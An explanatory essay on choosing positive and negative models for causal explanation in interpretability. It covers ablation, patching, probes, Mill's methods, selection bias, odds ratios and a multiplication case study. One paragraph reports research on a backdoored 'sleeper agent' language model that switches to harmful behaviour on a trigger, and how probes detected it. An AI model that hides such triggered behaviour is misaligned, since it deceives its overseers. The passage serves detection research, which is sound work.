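# Choosing which models to compare when explaining a behaviour causally

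## What is a causal explanation of a model's behaviour?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Much of it concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, and much of it aims at causal explanation. A researcher picks a behaviour and looks for its causes. A behaviour here is something a model does that anyone can score from its outputs, such as multiplying correctly or refusing a request. A factor counts as a cause if changing it, while leaving everything else alone, would change the behaviour. Which factors a researcher can change depends on which models the study includes, so choosing the models is part of designing the experiment.

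In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design only a network's training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A mechanism is the set of internal parts and steps that produce a behaviour.

### How training makes a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, using a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of artificial neurons, which transforms the information at each position. Every layer uses weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while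 the model runs. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, and most of the experiments described below work by altering them.

Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds the network a passage of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them.

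The seed is a single number that fixes the random choices in a training run, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run. A model family is a group of models from one developer or lineage that share architecture, data or ancestor weights.

The Pythia suite, a family of openly released English-language models, has all of these. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) used nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and 16 checkpoints from every run for an experiment on attention heads. This gave 576 distinct sets of weights, all from one model family and trained on one body of text.

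### Intervening inside one model

Ablation means removing or neutralising an internal part of a model to see how the output changes. In practice, a researcher sets the part's activations to zero, or to their average value, and runs the model again. The standard example is a prompt with repeated text, such as the tokens A B C A B, which the model should continue with C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how a small transformer does this. A "previous-token head" in an early layer writes each token's identity into the position after it, so the position holding C also carries a trace of B. At the second B, an "induction head" in a later layer attends to the position with that trace, and the model predicts C. When researchers ablate induction heads in such small models, the models get worse at in-context learning (using earlier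 parts of the prompt to predict later ones), which is evidence that the heads cause the behaviour.

Activation patching replaces an internal signal with one recorded in another run. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$, let $M$ be a score computed from that output, and let $S$ be the part under test. The effect of $S$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

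where $\tilde{h}_S$ stands for the substituted activations and the rest of the computation proceeds as usual. Take the prompt "The capital of France is", and let $M$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Say that $M$ is 4 on the ordinary run (these numbers are invented). The researcher records the activations of $S$ on "The capital of Italy is" and pastes them into the French run. If $M$ falls to −3, the effect is 7, and $S$ carries information about the country that the model goes on to use. If $M$ stays at 4, then nothing that differs in $S$ between the two prompts matters to the answer, at least while the other parts run as normal. A part that does the same essential work on both prompts would also score zero, so the choice of the second prompt limits what the test can find.

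A circuit is a group of connected parts of a model that carries out a task. It is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers overwrite everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt. Real circuits are seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, but they cite no study for the figure. Models also contain redundant pathways, so a part may contribute to a behaviour even if ablating it has no effect.

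A probe is a much weaker tool than either of these. It is a simple predictor trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers. The probe may instead have picked up something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. A complex enough probe can even fit noise, so researchers usually train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones.

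A probe can detect a behaviour very accurately without explaining what causes it. Barez and colleagues recount an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then switched to a harmful policy. The researchers recorded activations on pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other to get a direction in activation space. Scoring new inputs along that direction separated triggered from untriggered ones with an AUROC above 99% (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). This makes the direction an excellent detector, but the result does not show whether the model uses that direction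 to produce the harmful behaviour.

To find out, a researcher has to intervene. One way, amnesic probing, deletes what the probe reads. If $h$ is the activation vector and $w$ the probe's direction, the edited activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

which has no component left along $w$. If the behaviour now breaks down, the deleted information probably mattered, provided that the deletion did not damage neighbouring information too. If nothing happens, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses, for other methods to confirm.

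### Two different causal questions

The previous section was about how a single model produces a behaviour, which we will call the production question. People often confuse this with the question of why that model has the behaviour when another model does not, which we will call the difference question.

Trott defines a model instance, $m_{A,\theta,D}$, as a system with a particular architecture $A$, set of initial parameters $\theta$ (here, the weights) and training dataset $D$. He allows for further terms. The order of the data is an obvious candidate, since the seed usually fixes it along with $\theta$, and text seen late in training influences the finished model more than text seen early.

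An ablation or a patch compares $m_{A,\theta,D}$ with the same instance after one part is removed or one signal is exchanged, leaving $A$, $\theta$ and $D$ unchanged. The difference question requires comparing $m_{A,\theta,D}$ with some $m_{A',\theta',D'}$ in which at least one of these three terms has changed, so patching the original instance cannot answer it.

Suppose that a model multiplies correctly and that ablating a certain group of heads ruins its multiplication. This result gives no information about any other model. A model that cannot multiply may have working copies of the same heads but lose the answer at a later step, and a third model may multiply correctly by another route, without any such heads. To answer the difference question, a researcher needs at least one positive model, which shows the behaviour at or above a stated rate, and one negative model, which does not.

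Editing a single model until it loses a behaviour shows one way a model can lack that behaviour. Finding out whether another model lacks it in the same way still requires looking inside that other model. For some purposes, the models compared can be two checkpoints from one run, or one model before and after fine-tuning.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make a closely related distinction in *Position*, which argues for studying how behaviours arise during training. They distinguish asking why a model did X on input Y from asking why it developed the behaviour. They say the first question is useful to companies, for example for product assurance and compliance, but scientifically limited because the answer applies to only one set of weights. An account of the training process would apply to any model that the process yields.

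Inspecting only a finished model's weights can make a by-product of training look like a working part. Some image-recognition networks contain selective neurons, which respond to a single class of object, and researchers once thought these neurons might help explain how such networks work. Later experiments found that selectivity damages performance, and a study of training then explained the neurons as a remnant of its early stages.

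Researchers still need to answer the production question. To check whether the failing model lacks the multiplication heads, they must first know which heads multiply, which they can learn through ablation and patching in a model that succeeds. Even then, an internal difference between the two models is only a candidate cause, because it may be a side effect of the real one.

### From one model to a population

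Trott asks what we can learn about other models from a correct explanation of one. If researchers find a circuit in GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, which other models have that circuit, and what would justify saying so? He borrows psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which draws general conclusions from a sample because it can rarely observe everything it is about. The model population is the set of models researchers want to draw a conclusion about, and the models they examine are a sample from it.

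An auditor who must certify one deployed system has an idiographic task, which calls for a thorough study of that model rather than a population of models. Trott considers the objection that all interpretability research is idiographic, and replies that much of the field hopes to find "universal" circuits that recur across networks. He also considers the idea that automated tools will soon map the circuits of any new model on demand, leaving little reason to extrapolate from old ones. He replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike or different to make sense of the maps. The difference question would also remain, because researchers would still have to compare two complete maps and establish which of their many differences matters.

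Generalising also requires a standard for calling two mechanisms the same. Attention heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so "head 1 in layer 3" normally doesn't identify corresponding heads in two separately trained networks. On Trott's account, the parts must at least perform the same function. Forming at a similar time in training, or being in a similar place in the network, can strengthen the case that they are the same mechanism.

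The harder problem is that existing models are not a random sample of the models that could exist. Companies and laboratories built them for particular commercial or research purposes, and Trott concludes that they do not represent the space of possible models. He compares this with cognitive science, which long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. A researcher can respond by narrowing the claim. Nine seeds of one Pythia size, for example, are a very poor sample of language models but a reasonable sample of what that training recipe yields at that size.

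### What counts as signal

The choice of models also determines, often implicitly, what the explanation is about. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds treat the details peculiar to each seed as "noise to be averaged over, not signal to be accounted for". This is sometimes right. If a given neuron detects indirect objects in one run and does something else in the next, a claim about that neuron describes a chance feature of the run, and any stable fact lies at a more abstract level. But if some runs acquire a skill and others do not, averaging over seeds discards the variation that the difference question is about.

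A study of the effect of size might compare one small model with one large one. With only one training run at each size, it can't separate the effect of size from that of the random seed, so a quirk of either run will look like an effect of scale.

Biderman and colleagues extend the point to language. Where developers have disclosed their training data, it is often at least 90% English, yet papers on the resulting models usually announce findings about "language models". Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models trained in exactly the same way learn some languages more easily than others, so failing to specify the language may well matter. They find a similar confusion in data attribution, which traces a behaviour to the training examples responsible for it. Some methods estimate what would happen on average if one reshuffled the data and retrained. Others hold the actual run fixed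 and estimate how each example affected that one model. The results can differ, and published work commonly conflates them. *Position* reports no experiment of its own, but this part of its argument hardly needs one, because any comparison holds some things fixed and lets others vary, whether or not researchers chose them deliberately.

Interpretability research has drawn on a narrow range of models. Most circuit studies examine a single model, according to Biderman and colleagues, and often a single checkpoint of it. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't report whether GPT-2 Medium has it, or whether it would reappear under another seed. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the vast majority of mechanistic work covers three families: convolutional networks for images, text models based on BERT (a Google transformer from 2018), and text models based on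 GPT. These families are broad, closer to types of architecture than to one developer's releases. Some interpretability methods have since carried over from transformers to state space models, another architecture, but Sharkey and colleagues regard it as largely open whether the findings carry over too. Researchers who study only transformers cannot tell which of their observations are specific to transformers.

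## Why study models that lack the behaviour?

The reasoning behind comparisons between models dates back at least to John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843), which described several methods for finding causes by comparing cases. With the method of agreement, a researcher collects cases in which something happens and looks for the one circumstance they share. If a dozen models that multiply correctly had nothing in common except a certain kind of attention head, the head would be the cause of the multiplication, or possibly its effect. With the method of difference, a researcher compares a case in which the thing happens with one in which it does not. If the two differ in only one circumstance, and that circumstance occurs only where the thing happens, then it is the effect, the cause or "an indispensable part of the cause".

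Actual models never meet the first condition. Two language models that multiply will both predict tokens, will both have trained on many of the same web pages and will probably both be transformers, so a shared head is only one of many things they have in common. The method of difference avoids this problem, because anything common to both cases drops out of the comparison. But it needs a negative case, and in one of Mill's examples none exists. Every pendulum anyone has observed swung near the earth, so nobody can compare it with a pendulum that had no earth nearby. The method of agreement can't single out the earth either, because the sun was also present every time. Similarly, every transformer has attention heads, so comparing intact transformers, however badly some of them multiply, cannot show whether multiplication depends on having attention heads at all.

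With more than two models, a researcher can compare a group that shows the behaviour with a group that does not, which Mill called the joint method. The researcher can also check whether the behaviour gets stronger as the suspected cause does, which Mill called concomitant variation.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists, like interpretability researchers, often start from a striking outcome and look for its causes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) examined what goes wrong when they study only cases in which the outcome occurred. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable (the outcome to be explained). Suppose that countries A and B grow faster than countries C to G. To explain the difference, we need to find something that A and B have and the others lack. If we study only A and B, we can learn what they have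 in common, but not whether C to G have it too.

Her main example is economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown so quickly usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They had plausible reasons. Some argued that a controlled workforce attracts foreign investment, and others that an export industry needs cheap and disciplined workers.

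Geddes tested the claim on a much wider set of countries. She included Taiwan and every developing country with World Bank data, except Communist countries (the theory concerns capitalist and mixed economies), high-income oil exporters, countries with fewer than a million inhabitants, and countries that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war. She used US government human rights reports to score each country's repression of labour from 1 to 4. India and Jamaica, with free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes, scored 1. Syria scored 4, which meant that the state banned or wholly controlled unions, strikes hardly ever happened, or violence against workers was very severe. She then compared these scores with growth in national product per person from 1960 to 1982.

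The five favourite countries all had fairly high repression, but among them more repression did not go with more growth. It did in East Asia as a whole, where a straight line based on the repression scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth (an r² of 0.56). Across the full sample the r² was 0.07 and the line sloped slightly downwards. Some versions of the theory apply only after a country has reached a certain stage of industrialisation, so Geddes also looked at countries at least as advanced as South Korea. Among those countries the r² was 0.01.

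Specialists chose the East Asian countries for their region, but growth there averaged 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so they were in effect selecting for high growth. Similarly, a researcher who looks for the causes of multiplication in one company's largest models may be unintentionally selecting for that ability, if nearly all of those models are good at arithmetic.

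Geddes does not claim to have refuted the theory. Her test uses only two variables, and she accepts that adding others might reveal an effect and that experts could dispute some of her scores. Her four-point scale is crude, which tends to hide weak relationships. But the same scale showed a strong relationship within East Asia, so crudeness alone is unlikely to explain why the relationship disappears in the larger sample.

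### Counting models on both sides

Suppose a researcher has 12 positive and 12 negative models for multiplication, searches each for a certain kind of attention head, and finds it in 11 of the positive models. The table gives two possible results for the negative models.

| | Positive models | Negative models, scenario 1 | Negative models, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the head | 11 | 11 | 2 |
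| Without the head | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the head and the behaviour go together. Within a group, the odds of having the head are the number of models with it divided by the number without it. The odds ratio is the odds among the positive models divided by the odds among the negative models:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of positive models with and without the head, and $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for the negative models. In scenario 1 the odds ratio is $(11 \times 1)/(1 \times 11) = 1$, so the head is equally common in both groups and does not help predict which models can multiply. In scenario 2 it is $(11 \times 10)/(1 \times 2) = 55$. The positive models are identical in the two scenarios, so a researcher who examined only those would find the head in 11 out of 12 and could not tell which scenario was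 true.

The odds ratio also doesn't depend on the ratio of positive to negative models the researcher picks. Taking 12 of each makes half the sample positive, whatever the proportion in the model population. In scenario 2, 11 of the 13 models with the head can multiply, or 85%. With ten times as many negative models in the same proportions (20 with the head and 100 without), that would fall to 11 of 31, or 35%, but the odds ratio would still be $(11 \times 100)/(1 \times 20) = 55$. This makes it useful for behaviours so rare that researchers have to seek out positive models.

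But an odds ratio from 24 models is very imprecise. By the usual approximation, which is rough for counts this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to about 700 for the odds ratio of 55, and from about 0.06 to about 18 for the odds ratio of 1. So scenario 2 is good evidence that the head and the behaviour are associated, but the strength of the association remains very uncertain. Scenario 1 does not rule out a fairly strong association. These intervals also assume that the researcher chose the head in advance instead of finding it by searching through thousands of parts. If $b$ or $c$ is zero, the formula divides by zero, and a common remedy is to add 0.5 to all four counts.

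If any one of the four counts is missing, even the direction of the association can be unknown. *Thinking Clearly with Data* (Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler, 2021) illustrates this with oil and autocracy. Among countries that are not major oil producers, 29 are autocracies and 118 are democracies, so about 20% are autocracies. Among major oil producers, 11 are autocracies. Suppose we didn't know how many major producers are democracies. If there were 11, half of the major producers would be autocracies, a higher share than among other countries. If there were 44, the share would be 20%, about the same as elsewhere. If there were 99, it would be 10%, lower than elsewhere. The actual number is 9, so 55% of major producers are autocracies and the association is positive.

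Researchers' guesses about what weak models are like inside can be wrong, so they still need to count how many weak models have a given feature. Induction heads, for example, turn up even in very small transformers. Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler discuss a similar problem with the journalist Malcolm Gladwell's argument, based on the lives of great achievers, that mastering a difficult skill takes about 10,000 hours of practice. A defender might say that readers already know ordinary people haven't practised that much. But anyone who has worked full time at something for five years has practised for about that long, usually without becoming famous.

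### What a single exception can refute

Three models in scenario 2 do not fit the pattern. One positive model lacks the head, so the head is not necessary for multiplication in this population. Two negative models have the head, so it is not sufficient either. One exception is enough to refute a claim of necessity or sufficiency, however many other models fit the pattern. The odds ratio of 55 is compatible with all three exceptions because it measures only a tendency.

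Both claims are about a population of models, whereas circuit researchers usually call a part necessary within a single model. The head might be necessary in that narrower sense in each of eleven models, while the twelfth multiplies without it. Mill acknowledged that he had presented his methods under the simplifying assumption that each effect has only one cause. Separately trained networks may well violate that assumption.

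An exception matters this much only if the researcher has classified the model correctly. The twelfth positive model may have a head that the search missed, or it may have passed the multiplication threshold by luck.

Counting only extreme instances of a cause gives stronger evidence against the claim that the cause is sufficient, but weaker evidence against the claim that it is necessary. Geddes re-tested Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats set off revolutions in countries with a certain social structure. She looked at Latin American countries with this structure and counted only extreme threats, meaning defeat in war along with invasion or loss of territory. Of eight such defeats, only one, in Bolivia, led to a revolution within twenty years. The revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua followed no such defeat. The seven defeats without a revolution count against the idea that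 a threat is enough once the structure is in place. The Mexican and Nicaraguan revolutions do not show that a threat is unnecessary, because both countries may have faced serious threats that fell short of her strict criterion.

Likewise, a researcher who counts only unmistakable examples of the multiplication head can trust the finding that a negative model has one, but should doubt the finding that a positive model lacks one. If the search is lenient, the researcher can trust the finding that a positive model lacks the head, but should doubt the finding that a negative model has it.

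Exceptions are also good places to look next, since they may reveal a second route to multiplication or a later step that can fail.

### How far the criticism goes

Some political scientists concluded that researchers should avoid studies with no negative cases. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, think this advice is too strong, partly because it conflates two different problems by calling both selection bias.

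In statistics, selection bias is a systematic error that arises from how cases enter a sample. Choosing only cases with high scores on the outcome typically makes a real cause look weaker than it is. In Collier and Mahoney's illustration, the line relating cause to outcome has a slope of 0.77 across all the cases. When they keep only the cases that score at least 120 on an outcome scale running to 200, the slope falls to 0.18. Many of the remaining cases scored highly because of other factors, which obscure the effect of the cause being studied.

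The scholars of labour repression made a different mistake, treating high growth as a single outcome with no variation to explain and taking a feature that their cases shared to be its cause. Researchers who study models can make both mistakes. If they correlate the strength of an attention head with accuracy at multiplication, using only models that score above 90%, they will probably underestimate the head's importance. They may overestimate it if they merely note that all of these models have the head.

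Collier and Mahoney also defend studying positive cases alone. When little is known about an outcome, a researcher may learn more from studying one or two examples closely than from making a broad comparison before knowing what to measure. Such studies can also rule out candidate causes, as the positive model without the head does. Geddes agrees that they are good at suggesting causes but maintains that they cannot test them. The same seems true of close studies of a single successful model. Collier and Mahoney still recommend including some contrast, if only as a secondary comparison.

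Collier and Mahoney borrow Alan Garfinkel's idea of a "contrast space", the set of alternatives that make an outcome worth explaining. If the question is why a model refuses a dangerous request, the useful negative models are those that understand the request and comply. A model that outputs gibberish does not refuse either, but comparing it with a refusing model would mostly show why it cannot hold a conversation. Collier and Mahoney also say that researchers who work closely with a few cases should not have to compare contexts in which the causes probably operate differently. They would accept a narrower comparison even if it introduced some bias.

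### Do interventions make negative models unnecessary?

Unlike historians, interpretability researchers can ablate a head to turn a model that has the behaviour into one that lacks it but is otherwise identical. This comes very close to the ideal form of Mill's method of difference, so a single model may seem to supply all the variation they need.

An ablation is enough to answer the production question, which concerns how that one model multiplies. It is much better causal evidence than an odds ratio, which could be due to a confounder, a third factor that affects both the suspected cause and the behaviour. For instance, larger models might be more likely to have the head and also be better at multiplying for unrelated reasons.

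But in either scenario, ablating the head could stop all 11 of the positive models that have it from multiplying. In scenario 1, the head is a working part that nearly every model has, so most of the failing models must fail for some other reason. In scenario 2, the absence of the head is a promising explanation for most of the failures. The scenarios differ only in the negative models, so ablation in the positive models can't distinguish them.

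An ablated model is also an unusual negative model, because its later layers developed alongside the head and now receive inputs unlike those they had in training. A model that never developed the head had all of training to learn another way to do the same job, so the damage from an ablation may exaggerate how much a model loses by never having had the head.

Collier and Mahoney conclude that tracing events closely within a single historical case cannot overcome selection bias. Closer study improves the explanation of that case but doesn't make the case any more typical. Intervening on a model doesn't make it more typical either, though the parallel is imperfect because historians cannot ablate anything. Researchers can also intervene on models that lack the behaviour, for example by supplying the signal that a missing head would have produced.

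### Untrained transformers as a control

Models that lack the behaviour can also expose faults in interpretability methods. They can serve as negative controls, which are cases that lack the thing a method is supposed to detect. Researchers apply the same procedure to them as to the models that have the behaviour, and if the results are the same, the method is not detecting what they thought.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran such a control on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few items at a time, drawn from a long list. Researchers hope that each item, called a "latent", corresponds to a concept the model has learned. There are often tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have a language model read passages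 in which a latent is active and write an explanation of it. In a test called fuzzing, the language model then sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges, from the explanation alone, whether those tokens activate the latent. The explanation's score is the language model's AUROC on this task.

Heap and colleagues tested whether a high score is evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained autoencoders on several versions of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. One version was the trained model, and another was the same network before training. In two more, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each original set. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network, and the other randomised them too. Finally, as a control,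 they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so that the same token never entered the network in the same form twice.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores for the noise control were close to chance, which shows that the test does not give high scores to everything. Random networks did relatively badly at the smallest sizes, but their gap with trained networks narrowed as the models grew. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that such scores did separate trained from random networks with a single layer.

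Heap and colleagues' examples suggest how an untrained network can score so well. One latent from such a network responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. A random network still responds consistently to a consistent input, so an autoencoder can pick out individual words, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe.

The random networks show that high average scores are not enough evidence of learned concepts, which a researcher could have missed without that comparison. The finding comes from one model family and one explaining model, although it held when the researchers repeated some of the experiments with ten times as much data for the autoencoders. Heap and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest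 in trained models. Their random networks also could not explain why one trained model multiplies and another does not, because an untrained network lacks every learned skill.

They did find that the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens separated the two kinds of network. This entropy is low if the latent responds to one or two tokens and high if it responds to many. In trained models it rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The average scores had concealed that some latents in the trained models responded to many different tokens and still had explanations that scored well.

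## What can one success and one failure show?

It is more useful to compare a model that multiplies with one that training failed to teach than with an untrained network. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two small transformers of the same design to multiply two four-digit numbers and output the answer with no written working. One model answered every test problem correctly, and the other answered about 1% of them correctly. Two such models form a matched pair, meaning a positive and a negative model that are as alike as possible apart from one known difference, which here is meant to be the training method.

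### Two ways to train the same network

Bai and colleagues gave each network two layers with four attention heads because this was the smallest design that could learn the task by the successful method. They chose four-digit factors because this was the simplest case in which one method worked and the other did not. Both models started from random weights, so nothing learned from other text could affect the result, and both trained on the same 80,800 problems. All numbers were written backwards, units digit first, because carries move in that direction.

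One model was trained only on problems and answers. Bai and colleagues call this standard fine-tuning, although the model had no earlier training. We call the result the standard model.

The other model, which we will call the step-trained model, was trained with a method from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). CoT stands for chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. For 12 × 34, the training text at first includes the partial results 48 and 360 as well as the answer, 408. On each pass through the data, the researchers delete eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remain and the model has to do the working internally.

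The standard model stopped improving after 13 passes and was no better after 60. A larger network with 12 layers and eight heads, trained in the standard way, also got about 1% of the problems right.

### Why the middle digits are hard

Number the digits of each factor from right to left, starting at 0, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units digits. In long multiplication, column $k$ of the answer receives every product $a_i b_j$ for which $i + j = k$, plus a carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column to its right. The total is the running sum, $\hat{c}_k$:

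$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The answer digit $c_k$ is the last digit of the running sum, and the carry $r_k$ is the number left after removing that digit. For 47 × 86, the calculation goes as follows.

| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
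| 0 | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7×8 + 4×6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4×8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

47 × 86 is 4042. If we change 47 to 48, the answer becomes 4128, and the hundreds digit goes from 0 to 1. The only product in the hundreds column is 4 × 8, which has not changed, so the new units digit affected the hundreds digit through the carries.

With four-digit factors, the units digit of the answer depends on a single product. Digit $c_3$ depends directly on four products and, through the carry, on six more, and together these involve all eight digits of the problem. The leading digit, $c_7$, does not depend directly on any product, and a model can often estimate it from the first few digits of each factor. The middle digits, by contrast, need precise information from many distant places. The running sum combines this information into one number,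 which is enough to work out both the digit and the next carry.

### What differs inside the two models

Bai and colleagues first tested which digits of the problem each model's answer depended on. They replaced one digit of a factor with a random one and measured how much the model's scores for each answer digit changed. They did this on 1,000 problems for every combination of input position and answer digit. In the step-trained model, the changes followed the pattern that long multiplication requires. In the standard model, the middle answer digits did not depend on the low digits of the factors as they should.

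They then trained a linear probe on each model to read the running sum from the second layer, at the position where the model is about to output the digit. For columns 2 to 6, the probe's error was much smaller for the step-trained model than for the standard model. The standard model's larger error suggests that it never computes the running sum, although a more complex probe might have found the number there in another form.

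The attention patterns suggest how the step-trained model builds the running sum. In the first layer, each head attends to only two digits at a time, one from each factor, and stores the pair at the current position. Second-layer heads later attend to the few positions that hold the required pairs. For example, $c_2$ depends on $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, as well as the products behind the carry. While the model processes $b_2$, one first-layer head attends to $a_1$ and $b_1$ and another to $a_0$ and $b_2$. When the model outputs $c_2$, a second-layer head retrieves both pairs from the position of $b_2$, and other pairs from other positions. Bai and colleagues describe this as a tree that stores and retrieves partial products.

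The two models also represent digits differently. In the final layer of the step-trained model, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. In the standard model, the digits form no obvious pattern.

The two models differ internally in at least three ways (the running sum, the tree and the prism), and any of these could be a by-product of learning to multiply. The digit swaps intervene on the input, so they show what the answer depends on but not how the model computes it. Bai and colleagues did not ablate the heads in the tree, patch the running sum or move signals from one model into the other.

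### Where the standard model got stuck

The training runs gave a better clue. Bai and colleagues plotted the loss separately for each answer digit. Loss is a measure of error that reaches zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1. They also plotted the size of each digit's gradient, which measures how strongly errors on that digit push the weights to change.

The standard model learned the units, tens and leading digits almost at once, and the hundreds digit some time later. The loss on the other four digits, $c_3$ to $c_6$, levelled off well above zero. By then nearly all of the gradient came from those four digits, so a weak training signal does not explain the failure. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss even though much better weights exist. The 12-layer model also got stuck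 on the middle digits.

Scoring only whole answers hides this pattern. The standard model got about 81% of individual digits right. If that figure counts all eight digits equally, it got the four middle digits right at least 62% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

The same technique can break a task down further. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted addition problems by the carries they involve and plotted the loss for each group. The loss fell fastest on problems without a carry and was noisiest on those where one carry causes another. Before anyone examines the model's internals, curves like these can show which part of a skill it has not learned.

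### Training a model to compute the running sum

If the standard model fails because it does not compute the running sum, training it to do so should help. Bai and colleagues trained another two-layer model on problems and answers alone, but attached a linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer. They penalised the model whenever these predictors got the running sum wrong:

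$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the ordinary loss on the next token, $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$ at answer digit $k$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the added term. The new model reached 99% accuracy without seeing written working. It learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones, with $c_5$ last.

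This is much stronger evidence than the original comparison, because only the loss changed and the researchers had already identified the running sum as the likely cause. But an added loss also gives the model extra information about every problem and sends extra gradient to particular heads, which might help the model whichever quantity the researchers chose. A useful control, which Bai and colleagues do not report, would be an added loss on something irrelevant, such as the sum of all eight digits in the problem.

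The new model's mechanism includes a similar tree, but one of its second-layer heads also attends to all the digits needed for the current answer digit at once. Bai and colleagues say only that the two mechanisms are similar. If other arrangements can also work, the missing tree is too specific an explanation for the standard model's failure, whereas explaining the failure by the missing running sum is consistent with both successes.

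### What else differed between the two methods

The step-trained and standard models differ in more than whether they saw written steps. Bai and colleagues followed the procedure of Deng and colleagues, which also changes the task gradually and resets the optimiser (the program that turns gradients into weight changes) each time it removes more working. It occasionally removes extra tokens ahead of schedule to make the transitions smoother. When Deng and colleagues left out either the resets or the early removals on seven-digit multiplication, accuracy collapsed during training and never fully recovered.

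The step-trained model was also trained to predict more tokens. In Deng and colleagues' four-digit data, the working takes 46 tokens and the answer takes nine. If the working in the later study was about as long, the step-trained model had to predict roughly 270 tokens per problem over 13 passes, compared with 117 for the standard model. But the standard model was still failing after 60 passes, or 540 tokens per problem, so having fewer tokens to predict is unlikely to be the main reason it failed.

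Comparing one model from each method also can't show how reliably either method produces its result. Deng and colleagues trained two models on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random seed, and one of them failed to learn the task.

Training without written steps does not always fail. Deng and colleagues took GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it on 808,000 four-digit problems without written steps. It got 29% right. They also cite 95% accuracy for MathGLM-2B, a model with two billion weights that other researchers trained on arithmetic. The near-total failure in the matched pair therefore applies to small models with a particular dataset and format, not to transformers in general.

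### Other routes to the same skill

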